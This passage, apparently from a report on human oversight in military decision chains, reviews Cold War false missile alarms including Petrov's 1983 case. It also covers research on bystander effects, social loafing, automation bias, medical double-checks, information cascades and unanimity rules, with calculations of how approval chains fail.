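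Two of the changes concerned people. A secure telephone line was kept open between the command posts so that an officer could contradict a false display by voice. SAC's controller, who had previously alerted the crews on any indication, now normally had to compare NORAD's data with the sensor data first. By the end of June the Joint Chiefs had directed that no forces should move on computer-generated warnings unless direct sensor data confirmed them. That made precautions slower to start and gave a single sceptical officer a rule to cite.

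Hart and Goldwater also wanted to keep the people who judged whether an attack was under way separate from the people who would respond to it. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom made a similar point about the inquiry itself, urging Brzezinski not to leave it to the Joint Chiefs and SAC alone. Other repairs took years. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) found that the warning system still used incompatible computers and that the central command post had not yet received a power supply that would survive an outage.

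### Petrov and the five missiles, 26 September 1983

The evidence for the Soviet case comes mainly from the recollections of the people involved, especially Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel and the duty officer at a satellite warning centre south of Moscow. No public record gives a minute-by-minute account, as the American memos do. Petrov's superiors later criticised him for not keeping the log during the alarm. He replied that he was holding a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other.

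Shortly after midnight the system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The computer rated the warning at its highest level of reliability. Investigators later concluded that sunlight had reflected off high clouds at an angle that caused the satellite to misidentify it as the flame of a rocket engine.

Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. In interviews years later, he said that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he did not trust the new satellite system, and that the operators watching the satellite's images could not see a launch. Ground radars had not detected anything either, but that was weak evidence at first because a missile from America would take many minutes to rise above their horizon. Petrov also said he had not been sure he was right until the missiles failed to arrive. He was an engineer by training,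 and thought a colleague with a purely military background might have passed the warning on as real.

Stanislav Petrov could neither launch missiles nor veto a launch. His job was to classify the data for a chain of command that ran from the commanders of the warning forces through the General Staff to the political leadership under Yuri Andropov. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) nevertheless gives the popular version, in which "only a doubting overnight officer" prevented a Soviet retaliatory launch.

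Pavel Podvig, who has studied Russian nuclear forces for decades, considers the story more complicated because Petrov's report was one input into a larger system. His superiors could have waited for the radars, and five missiles looked nothing like the massive attack the Soviet warning system was built to detect. A wrong report from Petrov would still have had to convince several other people, some of whom had information he lacked. Podvig does not dispute that Petrov reasoned well about the five missiles.

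For Petrov alone to have prevented a war, everybody above him would have had to accept the warning and act on it before radar data could show it was false. As an illustration, if each of the three levels above him had an even chance of doing so, a mistaken report would have led to war one time in eight. If each had a one-in-ten chance, it would have done so one time in a thousand. These calculations treat the levels as independent, which they were not. A confident report from the duty officer would have made the officers at every level likelier to believe the warning, and they would all have been looking at data from the same satellite until radar data arrived.

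The timing was also bad. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and the American intelligence review that The World describes found that Soviet leaders did fear a US first strike. Leaders that fearful, with a few minutes to decide, might not have waited. The popular version is overstated, but Petrov's decision was important even on Podvig's reading, because removing even a one-in-a-thousand chance of nuclear war is a very large service.

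### Sensors, procedure and judgement

Independent sensors were the main reason the American false alarms were stopped. On 9 November 1979 they were almost the only reason, because the false attack was realistic and every command post had received it. An earlier alarm shows how much the order in which sensors report can help. In June 1978 a fault in a radar's computer led to a seven-minute threat assessment conference. Odom (1978) explained in *Daily Report Item* that an attack was very unlikely from the start, because that radar was one of the last systems in the warning sequence. Satellites and other radars should have detected a real attack first.

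On 6 March 1980, two procedures, advance notice and an open telephone line, stopped an operator's error from spreading. In June 1980, procedure did more to prolong the alarm than to end it. Officers had correct sensor data but still spent half an hour working through steps triggered by a display of random numbers. This was reasonable, because an officer who skipped the checklist and turned out to be wrong would have lost the bomber force.

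Individual judgement mattered most in 1983, because the best independent check was not yet available when Petrov had to report. He relied on what he knew about how wars start and about the equipment's weaknesses, neither of which was on his screen. In the American cases, it is difficult to name one person who stopped anything. The officers who doubted the data did not have to refuse an order to attack, because none had come, and without one the missiles stayed where they were. Only the precautions had to be actively called off, and the cancellation did not reach everyone.

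### What a record of averted disasters can prove

Brown assured Carter in 1980 that there was "no chance" of anyone taking an irreversible step on ambiguous computer data. The record cannot support anything so strong. If each alarm of a certain kind has a probability p of ending in disaster, and the alarms are independent, the chance of surviving n of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With the four threat assessment conferences, the chance of seeing no disaster stays above 5% for any p up to about 53%. Four escapes are therefore compatible, at the usual statistical standard, with a system that fails half the time. Nobody believes the risk was that high, but the reasons for thinking it lower come from knowledge of how the system worked, such as its separate sensors, far more than from the count of escapes. Using all 147 conferences on possible threats lowers the limit to about 2%. If conferences continued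 at the rate of those 18 months, a 2% risk would still mean about two disasters a year.

The alarms were also a favourable sample. None of the American ones came during a direct military confrontation with the Soviet Union. Sagan argues that officers might have reacted more strongly if relations had been worse, or if real Soviet test launches had coincided with the false data. The sample is also subject to a selection effect, because a false alarm that led to nuclear war might have left nobody to record it.

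A single case can still prove that something is possible. The alarm of 3 June 1980 proves that a unit can keep responding to an alarm after the people best placed to know have found no threat, and that officers can disbelieve a computer within minutes when they have other evidence. After the November alarm, Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote that false alerts were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

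All of these alarms were false, so an officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have been as accurate as Petrov. We therefore can't tell from them how often careful officers would wrongly dismiss a real attack, the false stop that matters most to a nuclear planner. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would teach people to ignore a true one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers who handled the bad data so well could have coped if a real attack had followed immediately, but had no answer.

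## Whether people check less carefully when others also check

The 93.6% figure for three officers with vetoes assumes that each checks as carefully as an officer working alone. A long-standing reason to doubt this is the psychological kind of *diffusion of responsibility*, people's tendency to do less when others share the duty.

### A seizure over the intercom

In 1964 the New York Times reported that 38 people had watched from their flats while a man murdered a young woman, Kitty Genovese, and that none of them had called the police. *Would I Be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) notes that later research questions that account. At the time, commentators blamed the apathy of city life. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané suspected that the number of witnesses was part of the explanation, because each witness could see lights and figures in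 other windows and suppose that somebody else was already acting.

Darley and Latané tested the idea on 72 students at New York University. Each student sat alone in a small room and discussed the problems of college life over an intercom with what seemed to be other students but were recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned being prone to seizures, and later began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not find out what anyone else was doing. The researchers varied how many other people the student believed were listening, and timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the seizure.

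| Others thought to be listening | Students tested | Reported before the fit ended | Average time to report | Chance that at least one listener would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column uses Darley and Latané's formula for the chance that at least one person in a group of n will help, 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, where P is the chance that each person helps. When everyone must approve a strike, the same formula gives the chance that at least one person refuses, with P as each person's chance of refusing. By the end of the seizure, the victim was about equally likely to get help whether one, two or five people were listening, because each person was less likely to help in a larger group, which almost exactly offset the greater number of possible helpers.

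Forty-five seconds into the fit, a lone listener had about a 50% chance of having helped, while no student who believed four others were listening had yet done so. After the first minute, the chance that somebody would help was high in every condition. A delay like this would matter little in a review with an hour to spare, but an officer with ninety seconds could lose the chance to refuse.

Every student who believed they were the only listener eventually reported the seizure, compared with 62% of those who thought there were four others. The students who stayed in their rooms did not seem indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Students in the larger groups said they had been aware of the other listeners but that this had not affected what they did, though their response times suggest otherwise. The groups were small, and the 31%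 represents only four of thirteen students.

### Danger and street fights

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled the experiments that followed and confirmed that people are generally less likely to help when others are present, but found that the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. One plausible reason is that danger removes any doubt that somebody needs help. It is unclear whether the effect would also be weaker in a strike review. A strike is extremely dangerous to the people under it, but the officer approving it may see only a rectangle around a roof.

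Philpot and colleagues studied 219 street-camera recordings of public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. Interventions included making calming gestures, pulling an aggressor away and comforting a victim. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts, with no clear difference between the three countries. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that somebody would intervene by 1.10, so ten more would multiply them by about 2.6.

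On average, about sixteen bystanders were present and just under four intervened. Roughly three-quarters did nothing, but in most cases somebody helped. This is compatible with the seizure experiment, because each person can become less willing to help while the chance that anyone helps rises. The street also differed from the intercom in ways that favour helping. Bystanders could see whether anyone else had stepped in, and some may have been friends of the people fighting, since the researchers counted everyone except the two original opponents as a bystander.

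### Why an approving officer differs from a bystander

An officer in an approval chain has a standing duty to look at each request and usually leaves their name on the record, whereas a bystander has to notice an emergency and then decide that it is their business.

Doing nothing also has a different result. A bystander who freezes leaves the victim without help, but a strike waits if the officer who must approve it freezes. The danger with that officer is that they approve the strike after a careless look. An operator *on* the loop is much closer to the bystander, because the strike can go ahead if they merely hesitate to stop it.

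For most approval chains, the more relevant research is therefore on *social loafing*, the tendency to put less effort into a task when working with others than when working alone. For example, people pull less hard on a rope and clap more quietly in a group. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews the conditions that encourage loafing. People loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a co-worker is performing well, and when everyone's contributions duplicate each other. Signatures work against the first condition, but the other two apply almost fully to an officer who reviews a good AI system's output after two colleagues have approved it.

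People can also work harder in groups. They may put more effort into simple, familiar tasks when others are present, or try to make up for a weak partner. We cannot determine from theory alone whether people check orders more or less carefully when others also check them.

### Two people watching one machine

Aviation psychologists asked early on whether a second crew member catches automation errors that the first one misses. In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone. In this line of research, participants perform simulated flying tasks with a monitoring aid that announces events and recommends responses. The aid occasionally fails to announce an event or makes a recommendation that the instruments contradict.

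Skitka and colleagues found that crews and people working alone were equally likely to miss events the aid had not announced, and equally likely to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but did not help them notice what the aid had missed. If crew members' errors had been independent, crews would have missed far fewer events than people working alone, so something removed nearly all the benefit of the second person. Crew members may have loafed, or both may have trusted the same aid, but the error counts do not show which.

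To separate them, researchers have to record what people look at. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey at the Technical University of Berlin built a task for this, which they describe in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*. Participants do three jobs at once in a simulated chemical plant control room, including cross-checking a highly reliable automated process.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two experiments that used a task of this kind with three groups. The first group worked alone. The second worked in pairs and understood that only the pair's joint performance would count. The third also worked in pairs but expected feedback on their individual performance. People in the second group cross-checked the automation less often than people working alone, and each found 25% fewer of its failures. Together, these pairs did no better than one person. In the third group, the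 loss disappeared and pairs outperformed individuals.

A loss of 25% each should not normally be enough to cancel the value of a second person. If someone working alone finds a share p of the failures, two people who each find 0.75p and err independently will together find

1 − (1 − 0.75p)²,

which is greater than p unless p is above about 89%. Either the people working alone were already finding nearly everything, or partners tended to miss the same failures, or the experiments had too few participants to show a modest advantage. In the three-officer example, where p is 60%, two officers with this loss would still stop about 70% of bad actions.

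Other research on pairs is mostly discouraging. McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, searched for quantitative studies from outside healthcare and found only nine, in aviation, chemical manufacturing and laboratory tasks such as proofreading. None showed that two people detected errors better than one. This gives little support to a practice that high-risk industries have used for decades, but nine studies of mostly fair quality are also weak grounds for abandoning it.

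How the pair works together seems to matter. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs for 32 minutes, looking for misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Participants were also more accurate when they only had to match items than when they had to analyse and combine information. An officer comparing the coordinates in two documents is matching, but deciding whether a building is still a barracks takes analysis. Double-checking therefore probably works least well for the barracks decision, even though it is the most important one to get right.

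### Being second in line

Officers in an approval chain usually act one after another, and each can see that the earlier ones approved. Cymek's 2024 experiments tested this arrangement with simulated breast scans. Participants searched 320 noisy images for a rotated letter E, which stood for a tumour, among similar letter Fs. They had to uncover each image bit by bit with the mouse, so Cymek could measure how much of it they inspected and for how long. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second member of a pair.

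In a blind version with 60 participants, the second inspector could not see what the first had marked. Both inspectors searched as long and as widely as people working alone. Pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for a single inspector. The pairs' result is slightly better than would be expected from two people inspecting independently. Pairs also raised nearly twice as many false alarms, as would be expected when a second person can also veto.

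In an open version with 57 participants, the second inspectors saw marks they believed came from their partner. Cymek had in fact scripted the marks, which were correct for the first 240 images and then stopped, leaving nine targets unmarked. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was statistically clear. After the marks stopped, second inspectors found 3.05 of the nine unmarked targets, barely fewer than the 3.21 found by people working alone.

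The larger change was in false alarms. Second inspectors who could see a partner's marks raised an average of 0.42 false alarms, compared with 1.58 for people working alone. They may have decided to add a mark only when they felt sure. For a command that worries about false stops, this looks like an improvement, since the second inspectors found almost as many real targets. But it may also be an early sign that people become more reluctant to disagree with a colleague.

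In other experiments that Cymek reviews, participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other jobs. Those who came second and could see a reliable partner's verdicts did check much less, and they missed more defects, though the pairs still found more than people working alone. Cymek suspects that the extra workload encouraged people to leave the checking to their partner. This is a reason to expect more loafing from a duty officer with three screens and a telephone than from a volunteer with one task.

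The quality of the first check also affects how carefully the second person checks. In an experiment on proofreading, people who followed a highly reliable reader spent less time on the document and missed more errors, while people who followed a less reliable reader did not. In another experiment, on finding cracks in copper components, the first inspector found only 66% of the faults, and the second was no less careful, even when told that the first was very experienced. People seem to adjust their effort to how well they see their partner perform. A human reviewer is therefore most likely to check less carefully when the AI system is right nearly every time.

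### Looking without noticing

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) replaced the human partner with an industrial robot arm called Panda. They analysed data from 42 students, who searched images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults for about 90 minutes. Half worked alone. The other half believed that Panda had already inspected each board, and saw red squares around the defects it had apparently found. These inspections were staged so that the marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session and then missed five defects.

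Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects, and students working after the robot found 3.30. Mouse data showed that both groups uncovered around 90% of each board and spent about the same time on it. The groups also gave similar answers when asked about their effort and how responsible they felt for the task. Cymek and colleagues conclude that the students with a robot partner kept up the routine of searching but paid less attention to what they uncovered.

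These two failures leave different traces. In the chemical-plant experiments, people looked less often, which a command could detect from a log of which files an officer opened and for how long. The students with the robot would have passed such an audit. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that some professional airline pilots "remembered" seeing expected signals that had not appeared, so pilots may not even be able to report the lapse afterwards. An operator's sincere statement that they checked the image is therefore weak evidence that they took it in.

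The robot experiment also shows how a chain can become more reliable overall while its last check gets worse. Panda marked 91 of the 96 defects. If the students left its correct marks in place, each human and robot pair found about 98% of the defects, compared with 80% for a person working alone. If the students had stayed as alert as those working alone, the pair would have found about 99%. The lapse roughly doubled the number of defects both partners missed, from 0.8 to 1.7 per participant. A manufacturer might accept that, but in a strike review the human is there to catch the errors the machine misses.

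The evidence is still modest. The test had five defects and two small groups. Cymek and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that found no drop in performance when people packed gift bags alongside a robot, although the participants reported making less effort. *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, by Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues, extends the idea to software. It uses the term "algorithmic loafing" for people following a machine's recommendation because they are reluctant to think it through. The paper reviews how the problem could arise and how to reduce it, but does not include a new measurement of its size.

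### Double-checks on hospital wards

For decades, hospitals have required two nurses to check some medicines, so their wards show what happens to a second check after it becomes routine. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) sent observers to nine wards of a children's hospital. The observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients and recorded how each check took place. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

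Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses almost always did one, but only 36 of these checks, or 1%, were independent. In 92.5% of cases the check was *primed*, meaning one nurse gave the other information that could influence the result, such as what the dose should be. Required double-checks were not clearly linked to fewer errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. The comparison had limited power to detect a difference because only 231 of the 3,563 doses had an incomplete check or none.

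For the other 1,577 doses, nurses could choose whether to double-check, and they did so about a quarter of the time. The odds of an error were 29% lower when they did. Choosing to check may make people pay attention, or the nurses who chose to check may already have been more careful. The observations cannot show which explanation is right, or how well independent checks work, since there were so few of them. They do show that a rule requiring a second person can produce near-perfect compliance with hardly any independent checking. Double-checks took 6.4 minutes on average.

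*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a wider review of the hospital literature, similarly found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors. Only three of the thirteen studies it reviewed were randomised.

Research on daily practice helps explain why. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, another review, lists frequent interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary. It also warns that a completed record does not mean anyone made an independent, mentally active check. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, called the primed checks "performative at best". One nurse there saw no reason to repeat the whole process for an unchanged dose: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".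 This reasoning is a sensible way to save time when errors are rare, but it fails when the dose changes. A staff officer who has seen the same building on a target list for years could easily reason the same way.

*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes how double-checks failed in simulated emergencies. Nurses made 29 errors before the double-check that they could still have corrected, and all 29 reached the patient. In 14 cases the nurses checked the faulty step but didn't notice the error. In the other 15, the check seems not to have covered the faulty step.

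### Feeling responsible

The operator at the end of an AI-assisted chain can often do little except accept or refuse a single proposal. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how such a narrow choice affects people's sense of responsibility. Their 274 participants watched ten videos in which a delivery drone ran into trouble. Each time, they had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI blocked the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. The final situation led to a crash whichever action they chose.

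Participants who had only one action available felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else. They also felt that they had done less to cause it and knew less about why it happened. People with two available actions felt as responsible as people with six. Participants with one action also decided faster and made better decisions, which is unsurprising because the AI never blocked the correct action in the first nine situations. Very few people in any group used their right to reject everything, which happened in fewer than 2% of decisions.

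An operator who can only accept or refuse one nominated target is in a similar position to the participants with one action, and may also feel that the decision belongs to somebody else. But refusing a strike prevents it, whereas the participants could not save the drone by rejecting every action. An operator who knows this has a real choice, and the experiment suggests that a real choice preserves people's sense of responsibility. The participants' feeling may also have been accurate, since those with one action did have less control over the result.

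It is less certain that feeling responsible makes people check better. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. But when experimenters told pilots they would be accountable, performance did not change significantly. Careful pilots may simply feel more accountable. The students who worked after the robot said they felt responsible and still missed more. In the 2018 chemical-plant experiments, however, expecting individual feedback was enough to restore people's checking. Expecting someone to look at one's own results may work better than a general reminder of duty, though the tasks and participants differed too much for a firm comparison.

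### How large the loss would have to be

In the three-officer example, three officers with vetoes do worse than one working alone only if each officer's refusal rate for bad actions falls from 60% to below about 26%, a relative drop of more than 56%. With two officers, the break-even rate is about 37%, a relative drop of 39%. The table compares these thresholds with the drops measured in experiments. In one experiment, described in Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, students worked with or without an automated monitoring aid.

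| Experiment | Alone or unaided | With others or an aid | Loss for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darley and Latané, one other listener | 85% | 62% | 27% |
| Darley and Latané, four other listeners | 85% | 31% | 64% |
| *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, no individual feedback | – | – | 25% |
| Cymek and colleagues, after a robot | 85% | 66% | 22% |
| Cymek, second inspector who sees earlier marks | 36% | 34% | 5%, within chance |
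| Skitka, events the aid failed to announce | 97% | 59% | 39% |

No one with an assigned duty to check lost as much as 56%. The only larger loss was among students who had no duty to act and thought four strangers were also listening. Skitka's result matches the threshold for two officers, but it measures reliance on a machine, not the effect of a second human.

Sagan's warning that guards may shirk and Bunn's reply both relied on invented numbers, which can be roughly checked against the seizure experiment. With four others present, each guard would be 80% less effective under Sagan's curve and 48% less effective under Bunn's. The loss measured in the experiment was 64%, between the two. Most experiments on assigned checkers have used no more than two people, so nobody knows whether the loss keeps growing in a chain of five or six.

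Checking less carefully can do harm even when three officers still stop more bad actions than one would alone. If each officer's chance of refusing a bad action falls by a quarter, from 60% to 45%, the three together stop 83.4% of bad actions instead of 93.6%. That is still far better than the 60% one officer would stop alone, but the share they miss rises from 6.4% to 16.6%, more than two and a half times as many.

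The order of the officers provides some protection. If only the later ones slacken, the chain still stops at least 60% of bad actions, because the first officer refuses that many. Cymek's first inspectors did not slacken in either experiment. Those who knew that a partner would see their marks searched a little longer than people working alone, although the difference could be due to chance. An AI system in the first position will not slacken because a human checks after it, but the command that buys it might accept a less reliable system because it expects the human to catch errors.

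Loafing is more dangerous when the officers also depend on the same information. Suppose each officer's refusal rate has fallen to 45% and their errors are linked by the formula from the nuclear engineers' handbook. At the handbook's high level of dependence, 50%, the three officers stop 67% of bad actions. Once dependence passes about two-thirds, the three do worse than one careful officer. The highest estimates from the simulated reactor were above that level, so this could realistically happen. The calculation may count some of the loss twice, since relaxing after a colleague's approval is one cause of dependence.

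Laboratory experiments may also understate the loss. Participants know they are being studied, and a session lasts an hour or two, while a nurse or duty officer may repeat the same check for years. The hospital results are compatible with the second nurse contributing almost nothing. Even then, the patient would be no worse off than with one nurse, provided the first nurse remained as careful as before.

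These totals can hide a weakening of one operator's veto. Suppose a bad strike contains a mistake that only the last operator can recognise, perhaps because they have worked in the district. Alone, this operator would refuse the strike 60% of the time. If adding two more approvers makes the operator a quarter less likely to refuse, the chance that anyone stops the strike falls to 45%. The larger chain would stop more bad strikes overall but fewer of this kind.

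## Why an operator who has doubts may still approve

An operator can check a strike file carefully, find something wrong with it and approve it anyway. The operator may have lost their nerve, but they may also be reasoning soundly. If two colleagues have already approved the file, they may have seen something the operator missed. How far the operator should defer to them depends on how strongly their approvals indicate that the file is correct.

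### Two approvals against one doubt

Suppose a missile warning is equally likely to be real or false before anyone examines it, and each person's evidence is correct 80% of the time. If one operator's evidence indicates a false warning, that operator, working alone, should put the chance of a real threat at 20%. But two colleagues, each with separate evidence, have already approved the warning as real.

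The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the chance that the warning is real divided by the chance that it is false. The odds start at 1. Evidence that says "real" turns up 80% of the time when the warning is real and 20% of the time when it is false, so each such piece multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Evidence that says "false" divides them by 4. With two approvals and one doubt, the odds are

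1 × 4 × 4 ÷ 4 = 4,

which is a chance of 80%. The operator should now think the threat is probably real, despite holding evidence that it is not.

If both colleagues only repeated one AI output, and that output is also right 80% of the time, their approvals amount to a single piece of evidence. The odds are then

1 × 4 ÷ 4 = 1,

which is a chance of 50%.

Real chains often fall between these cases, because the second colleague has separate evidence but has also seen the first approval. If that evidence indicated a false warning, it would exactly cancel the first approval, and the colleague might decide by coin toss. A colleague who tosses a coin in that situation approves 90% of the time when the warning is real and 60% when it is false. The second approval then multiplies the odds that the warning is real by only 1.5, and the doubting operator should put the probability that it is real at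 60%.

The table shows the doubting operator's final estimate for three different starting points.

| What the two approvals rest on | Half of cases are real | 1 in 10,000 is real | 99 in 100 are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate pieces of evidence | 80% | 0.04% | 99.7% |
| Separate evidence, but the second colleague saw the first approval | 60% | 0.015% | 99.3% |
| One AI output that both repeat | 50% | 0.01% | 99.0% |

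An operator who thinks a wrongful launch would be 99 times as bad as wrongly holding back should approve only if the chance of a real threat is above 99%. In the first column, this operator should refuse whether or not the approvals are independent. Four independent approvals would bring the chance to 98.5%, which is still too low, but five would bring it to 99.6%, which is high enough to approve.

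Far fewer than half of nuclear attack warnings are real. American command posts held 147 conferences on possible threats in 1979 and early 1980, and none of the threats turned out to be an attack. If one warning in 10,000 is real, the chance of a real attack after two independent approvals and one operator's doubt is 0.04%. Even if the operator's own evidence also pointed to an attack, the chance would be only about 0.6%. It would take eleven independent approvals to outweigh one doubt and raise the chance to 99%.

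In routine conventional targeting, most files describe genuine military targets, which counts against an operator's doubts. Suppose that 99 of every 100 files do. An operator with contrary evidence and no colleagues should put the chance that the target is genuine at 96%, and should refuse if the standard is 99%. Two independent approvals raise the chance to 99.7%, so the same operator should approve. If both approvals repeat one AI output, the chance is 99.0%, which equals the standard. An operator who mistakes one source for two will therefore feel fairly confident approving a strike that they should still be undecided about.

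These figures apply only if the colleagues' evidence bears on the operator's doubt, and often it won't. If the operator knows that a building has become a clinic, and the colleagues have checked only whether the coordinates match the file, their approvals are not evidence about the clinic and should not reduce the operator's doubt at all.

### When later approvals stop adding information

Sensible people who choose one after another can all end up following the first one or two. Two papers explained how in 1992: Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. An *information cascade* begins when people do best to copy earlier choices regardless of their own evidence.

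Banerjee imagined 100 diners choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. General opinion very slightly favours A. Ninety-nine of the diners have private evidence that B is better, but the one whose evidence favours A happens to choose first. The second diner sees this choice, treats it as cancelling their own evidence for B, and so follows general opinion and chooses A. Since the second diner would have chosen A with either kind of evidence, the third learns nothing from that choice, reasons the same way and also picks A, as do all the diners after them.

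In the missile-warning example, if officers approve any warning they think is more likely real than not, the cascade starts with the third officer. After two approvals, a third officer with contrary evidence still thinks the warning is 60% likely to be real, and approves. The fourth officer knows that the third would have approved regardless, so learns nothing from that approval and is in the same position. If all must approve, a false warning gets through whenever the first two officers pass it, which happens 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of the time. Three officers who each followed their own evidence would pass only 0.8% of false warnings. A tenth officer adds no protection, though the chain still does better than one officer alone, who would pass 20%.

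Bikhchandani and colleagues stressed that cascades are fragile. The people in a cascade can work out that it rests on very little evidence, so a small amount of new public information may overturn it. An officer who says "the radar shows nothing" gives later officers information to weigh that a silent approval would not.

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). Students guessed in turn which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each privately saw one ball from the urn and heard the earlier guesses. Cascades formed in a little over 70% of the rounds in which they were possible. But when Georg Weizsäcker pooled 13 such experiments in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010), he found that people gave their own evidence more weight than they should according to the theory. When the best choice was to follow the others, participants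 earned only slightly more than by choosing at random.

This stubbornness costs the individual money but helps the group, because later people can learn from a guess based on private evidence. It also suggests that the 12% figure is too pessimistic for people who feel free to disagree. The students were equals, though, and had no superior officer to contradict.

### Why a unanimity rule can weaken the doubter

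A person with doubts may give way even without seeing how anyone else has voted. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed this in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), a mathematical study of juries that can convict only if every juror agrees. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror with evidence of innocence can therefore reason that, if their vote matters, everyone else has probably seen evidence of guilt, so convicting may be right.

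If every juror reasoned this way and always voted to convict, the votes would carry no information and the reasoning would collapse. The stable result is that jurors with evidence of innocence vote to convict some of the time. Applied to officers voting on a missile warning, let p be the accuracy of each officer's evidence, q the certainty an officer needs before approving, n the number of officers and s the share of doubters who approve anyway. A doubter is torn when

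[(p + (1 − p)s) / ((1 − p) + ps)]ⁿ⁻¹ = qp / [(1 − q)(1 − p)].

The left side measures how strongly approval by all the others indicates a real threat. The right side is how strong that evidence must be to overcome one doubt. The results below assume that real and false warnings are equally likely, p is 80% and q is 50%.

| Officers | Doubters who approve anyway | False warnings that all approve | If all followed their own evidence |
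|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| 12 | 81% | 13.8% | almost none |
| Very many | nearly all | 15.7% | almost none |

Under these assumptions, adding officers with vetoes makes a missed stop more likely, though it would make one less likely if the officers decided independently. Each officer still has a full formal veto but becomes less willing to use it.

The result depends heavily on how much certainty the officers want. If they need 99% certainty, a doubter in a chain of four or five has no reason to approve, and in a chain of six only about 6% of doubters would approve. A command that makes clear how bad a wrongful strike would be may therefore protect the veto better than one that only requires a certain number of signatures.

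Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the prediction with groups of three and six in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). Under unanimity, between 30% and 50% of people whose evidence pointed to innocence voted to convict, which strongly supports the theory's account of how individuals vote. But the groups still reached fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction. A unanimity rule can therefore be safer overall even if it makes each doubter less reliable.

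Peter Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) added that jurors who want the same outcome have good reason to share their evidence honestly if they can talk before voting. They then don't have to guess what the others have seen, as an operator must when an approval chain passes on only a signature.

### Following a machine that is wrong

The operator weighs an AI recommendation as another approval, usually the first. Deferring to it can be reasonable. If an AI system is right 95% of the time and the operator's contrary evidence is right 80% of the time, the odds are 19 to 4 that the AI is right, a probability of 83%. Deference becomes *automation bias* when people give the AI's output more weight than its accuracy justifies. The opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting a machine's advice when it should be followed.

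The most direct military test so far was run at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. In each of ten rounds, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received possibly incorrect advice from what they believed was an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

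In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it, based on the paper's statistical model, was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Cadets also switched more often when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as thoroughly tested (8.5%) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). The description made almost no difference in the young public sample.

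Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that distrust is much more common than automation bias. These figures probably overestimate distrust. The cadets' figure comes from 516 trials, close to the total of about 524 easier rounds in which they should have received any AI advice. It therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

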